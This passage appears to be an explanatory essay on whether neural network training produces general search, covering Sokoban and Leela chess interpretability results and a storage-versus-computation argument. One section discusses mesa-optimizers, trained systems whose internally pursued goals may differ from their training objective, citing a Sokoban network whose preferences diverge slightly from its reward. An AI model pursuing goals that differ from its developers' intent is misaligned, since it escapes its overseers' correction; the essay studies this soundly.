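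Search still matters, mainly in new situations, where a system that searches can find a plan nobody anticipated, while one that relies on stored rules is likely to fail if those rules no longer fit. A system without search might therefore be easier to predict by testing it on many examples, but only if the tests cover the situations in which its rules matter. That may be hard when there are many rules.

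### Should training produce general search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The concern is that its goal might differ from the one its developers trained for. No clear examples existed at the time. Taufeeque and colleagues say in their 2025 study that the Sokoban network is one, and that its learned preferences differ slightly from its training reward because its activations ignore the cost of each step. This difference is harmless. Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on whether its path channels evaluate outcomes. The researchers interpret them that way, but this is open to dispute.

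A narrow search for box routes is much less general than a method that can find a plan for almost any goal. The argument that training will eventually produce such a method resembles the one about minimal circuits, in which search saves storage once the tasks are varied enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rules for each kind of problem take 1,000 parameters and a general search takes 200,000. For 50 kinds of problem, the rules take 50,000 parameters, fewer than search. For 1,000 kinds, they take a million, five times as many as search. Search could also handle kinds of problem that never appeared in training, for which the network would have no rules.

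The counterargument is that a network that has already learned heuristics may gain little from adding a general search, especially if it sees mostly familiar problems. Without heuristics, the number of possibilities grows too quickly to search, as the chess table shows, and many useful heuristics are specific to one domain. Training may also strengthen whatever worked early. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies learned early in training, since the arithmetic rules appeared early and stayed.

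The disagreement is about how training trades storage against computation, how varied the problems are, and whether a partly developed general search is useful enough for gradient descent to keep improving it. General search could still develop in networks that at first mostly use specialized rules, because it saves storage only when there are many kinds of problem. The Sokoban and chess results do not establish general search, because those searches might consist entirely of game-specific parts.

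The mechanisms researchers have described so far do look specialized. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads in Leela that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks. The Sokoban network's rules describe how boxes move from one square to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues got that network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle by strengthening the weights that extend its routes. Its method can therefore work on much longer routes than those in training, but the goal was still to push boxes onto targets.

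Changing the goal would test for general search more directly. Researchers could train a network on several goals within the same game, give it a new goal, and use patching to check whether it plans for that goal with the same components it used for the old ones. If the network instead needed further training to develop separate rules for each goal, its search would be no more general than the Sokoban network's.
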